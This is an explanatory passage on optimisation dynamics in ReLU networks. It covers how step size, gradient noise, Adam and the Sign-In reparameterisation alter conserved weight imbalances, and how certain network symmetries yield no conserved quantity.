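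Large steps can also lead to stationary points that gradient flow would avoid. In the one-neuron example with target 1, a balanced ReLU neuron never switches off under gradient flow. Hofmann shows that this also holds for gradient descent with step sizes up to 1.598, provided the first step leaves the neuron active. With larger steps, an oscillation can carry w below zero, where the gradient is zero, so the neuron stays off permanently.

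### Gradient noise and adaptive optimisers

In SGD, q varies from batch to batch, and this noise makes the imbalance drift even where the average gradient is zero. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) shows that, for any continuous invariance with a conserved quantity, the noise moves the weights towards members of the family with less total gradient noise.

For a ReLU neuron, we can see this from the formula for a single step. If δ is the random part of q, the noise adds on average

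η²(a² E‖δ‖² − E(w·δ)²)

to the imbalance, where E is the average over batches. The first term comes from noise in the input-weight gradient and the second from noise in the output-weight gradient. The drift stops when the two are equal.

If the noise is equally strong in all d input directions, E(w·δ)² equals ‖w‖² E‖δ‖²/d, and the drift stops at ‖w‖ = √d |a|. When the inputs are Gaussian, this is approximately the ratio of ‖w‖ to |a| in the flattest member of the family. When d > 1, this noise therefore leads to a positive imbalance, where the output weight can change sign. If the network fits every data point exactly, all the gradients are zero and the drift stops early.

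Adam and similar optimisers break the law more directly, because they scale each weight's gradient separately. A simplified version of Adam without momentum moves every weight at the same speed, in the direction that lowers the loss. In the example with w = 1, a = 2 and target −1, both weights fall equally fast, so w − a stays constant instead of the imbalance w² − a². When w reaches zero, a has fallen to 1 and the imbalance has gone from −3 to −1. This change does not shrink with the step size. Teleportation can change the imbalance in a single jump, because it rescales the weights to move them directly along the family.

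### Helping signs change in sparse training

Weight signs are especially important in sparse training, where most of the weights are removed. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, tested this on the image network ResNet50 with 90% of its weights removed. They kept the connections left by AC/DC, a method that alternates between dense and sparse training and reaches 74.68% accuracy on ImageNet. Retraining from AC/DC's final signs with new random magnitudes gave 74.88%. Retraining from its final magnitudes with random signs gave 70.94%.

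Their method, Sign-In, writes each remaining weight θ as a product uv and trains both factors. Up to a constant factor, θ then changes at the rate

−√(θ² + β) ∂L/∂θ,

where the positive number β depends on the difference u² − v². Because β is positive, the weight keeps moving as it passes through zero.

For a ReLU neuron with one input weight w and output weight a, this changes the conserved quantity to

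√(w² + β_w) − √(a² + β_a).

Suppose the neuron starts with w = 1 and a = −1, and fitting the target function requires a positive output weight. Ordinary gradient flow cannot make a positive, because the neuron is balanced. With β_w = 1 and β_a = 4, the conserved quantity is −0.82, and w is still 0.62 when a reaches zero. The output weight can therefore become positive while the neuron is active.

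Gadhikar and colleagues prove that, for n Gaussian inputs and β_a > β_w, a neuron whose w starts positive can learn the target with probability 1 − (½)^n. If w starts negative, no continuous reparameterisation helps, because w would have to pass through zero, where the gradient vanishes.

With more inputs, w can change direction without passing through zero, and the same β works for every weight. The conserved quantity now contains a term √(w_j² + β) for each input weight. If a balanced neuron has at least two nonzero input weights, they cannot all be zero when a reaches zero. In tests with five inputs, a negative initial a and β = 1 throughout, gradient descent never reached the correct sign, while Sign-In always did.

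The gains in large networks were smaller. For ResNet50 with a random 90% of its weights removed, Sign-In raised ImageNet accuracy from 71.56% to 72.19%, which is still below the accuracy of AC/DC. Gradient noise and weight decay shrink β during training, so Sign-In regularly rescales u and v to restore β without changing their product.

### Invariances that conserve nothing

Rescaling yields a conserved quantity because its direction (w, −a) is the gradient of half the imbalance. Sign flips and swaps have no such direction. They only ensure that gradient flow stays within the set of weights they leave unchanged if it starts there, such as the set where two neurons are identical. *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics* proves that for generic two-layer networks with analytic activations, symmetries account for every constraint of this kind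 that holds for all data and losses. For two neurons with one input and the activation e^z, the only constraint is that identical neurons stay identical and different ones stay different.

Even a continuous invariance may conserve nothing. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) find that networks with two hidden layers have some continuous invariances that conserve quantities and some that don't. If a group of neurons in the second hidden layer is on for every possible input to that layer, they act linearly, and we can mix their weights without changing the function. This invariance conserves each neuron's imbalance and, for each pair of neurons, the dot product of their input weights and biases minus the dot product of their output weights. These laws hold only while the weights keep the signs that make the neurons linear.

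The other kind of invariance shifts biases between layers. For example,

ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x + t) − 1 − t)

for every t of at least −1, because both sides equal ReLU(x − 1). The second neuron is off wherever moving the first neuron's kink could make a difference. If the weight between the two neurons is u instead of 1, the second bias has to change by −ut when the first changes by t.

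The gradient is perpendicular to this shift, as it is to rescaling. But the shift leaves u unchanged while its direction depends on u, and no function has a gradient of that form. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that such shifts yield no conserved quantity, even locally. They still create a flat direction at every smooth stationary point where they apply, but they do not restrict which of these points gradient flow can reach.
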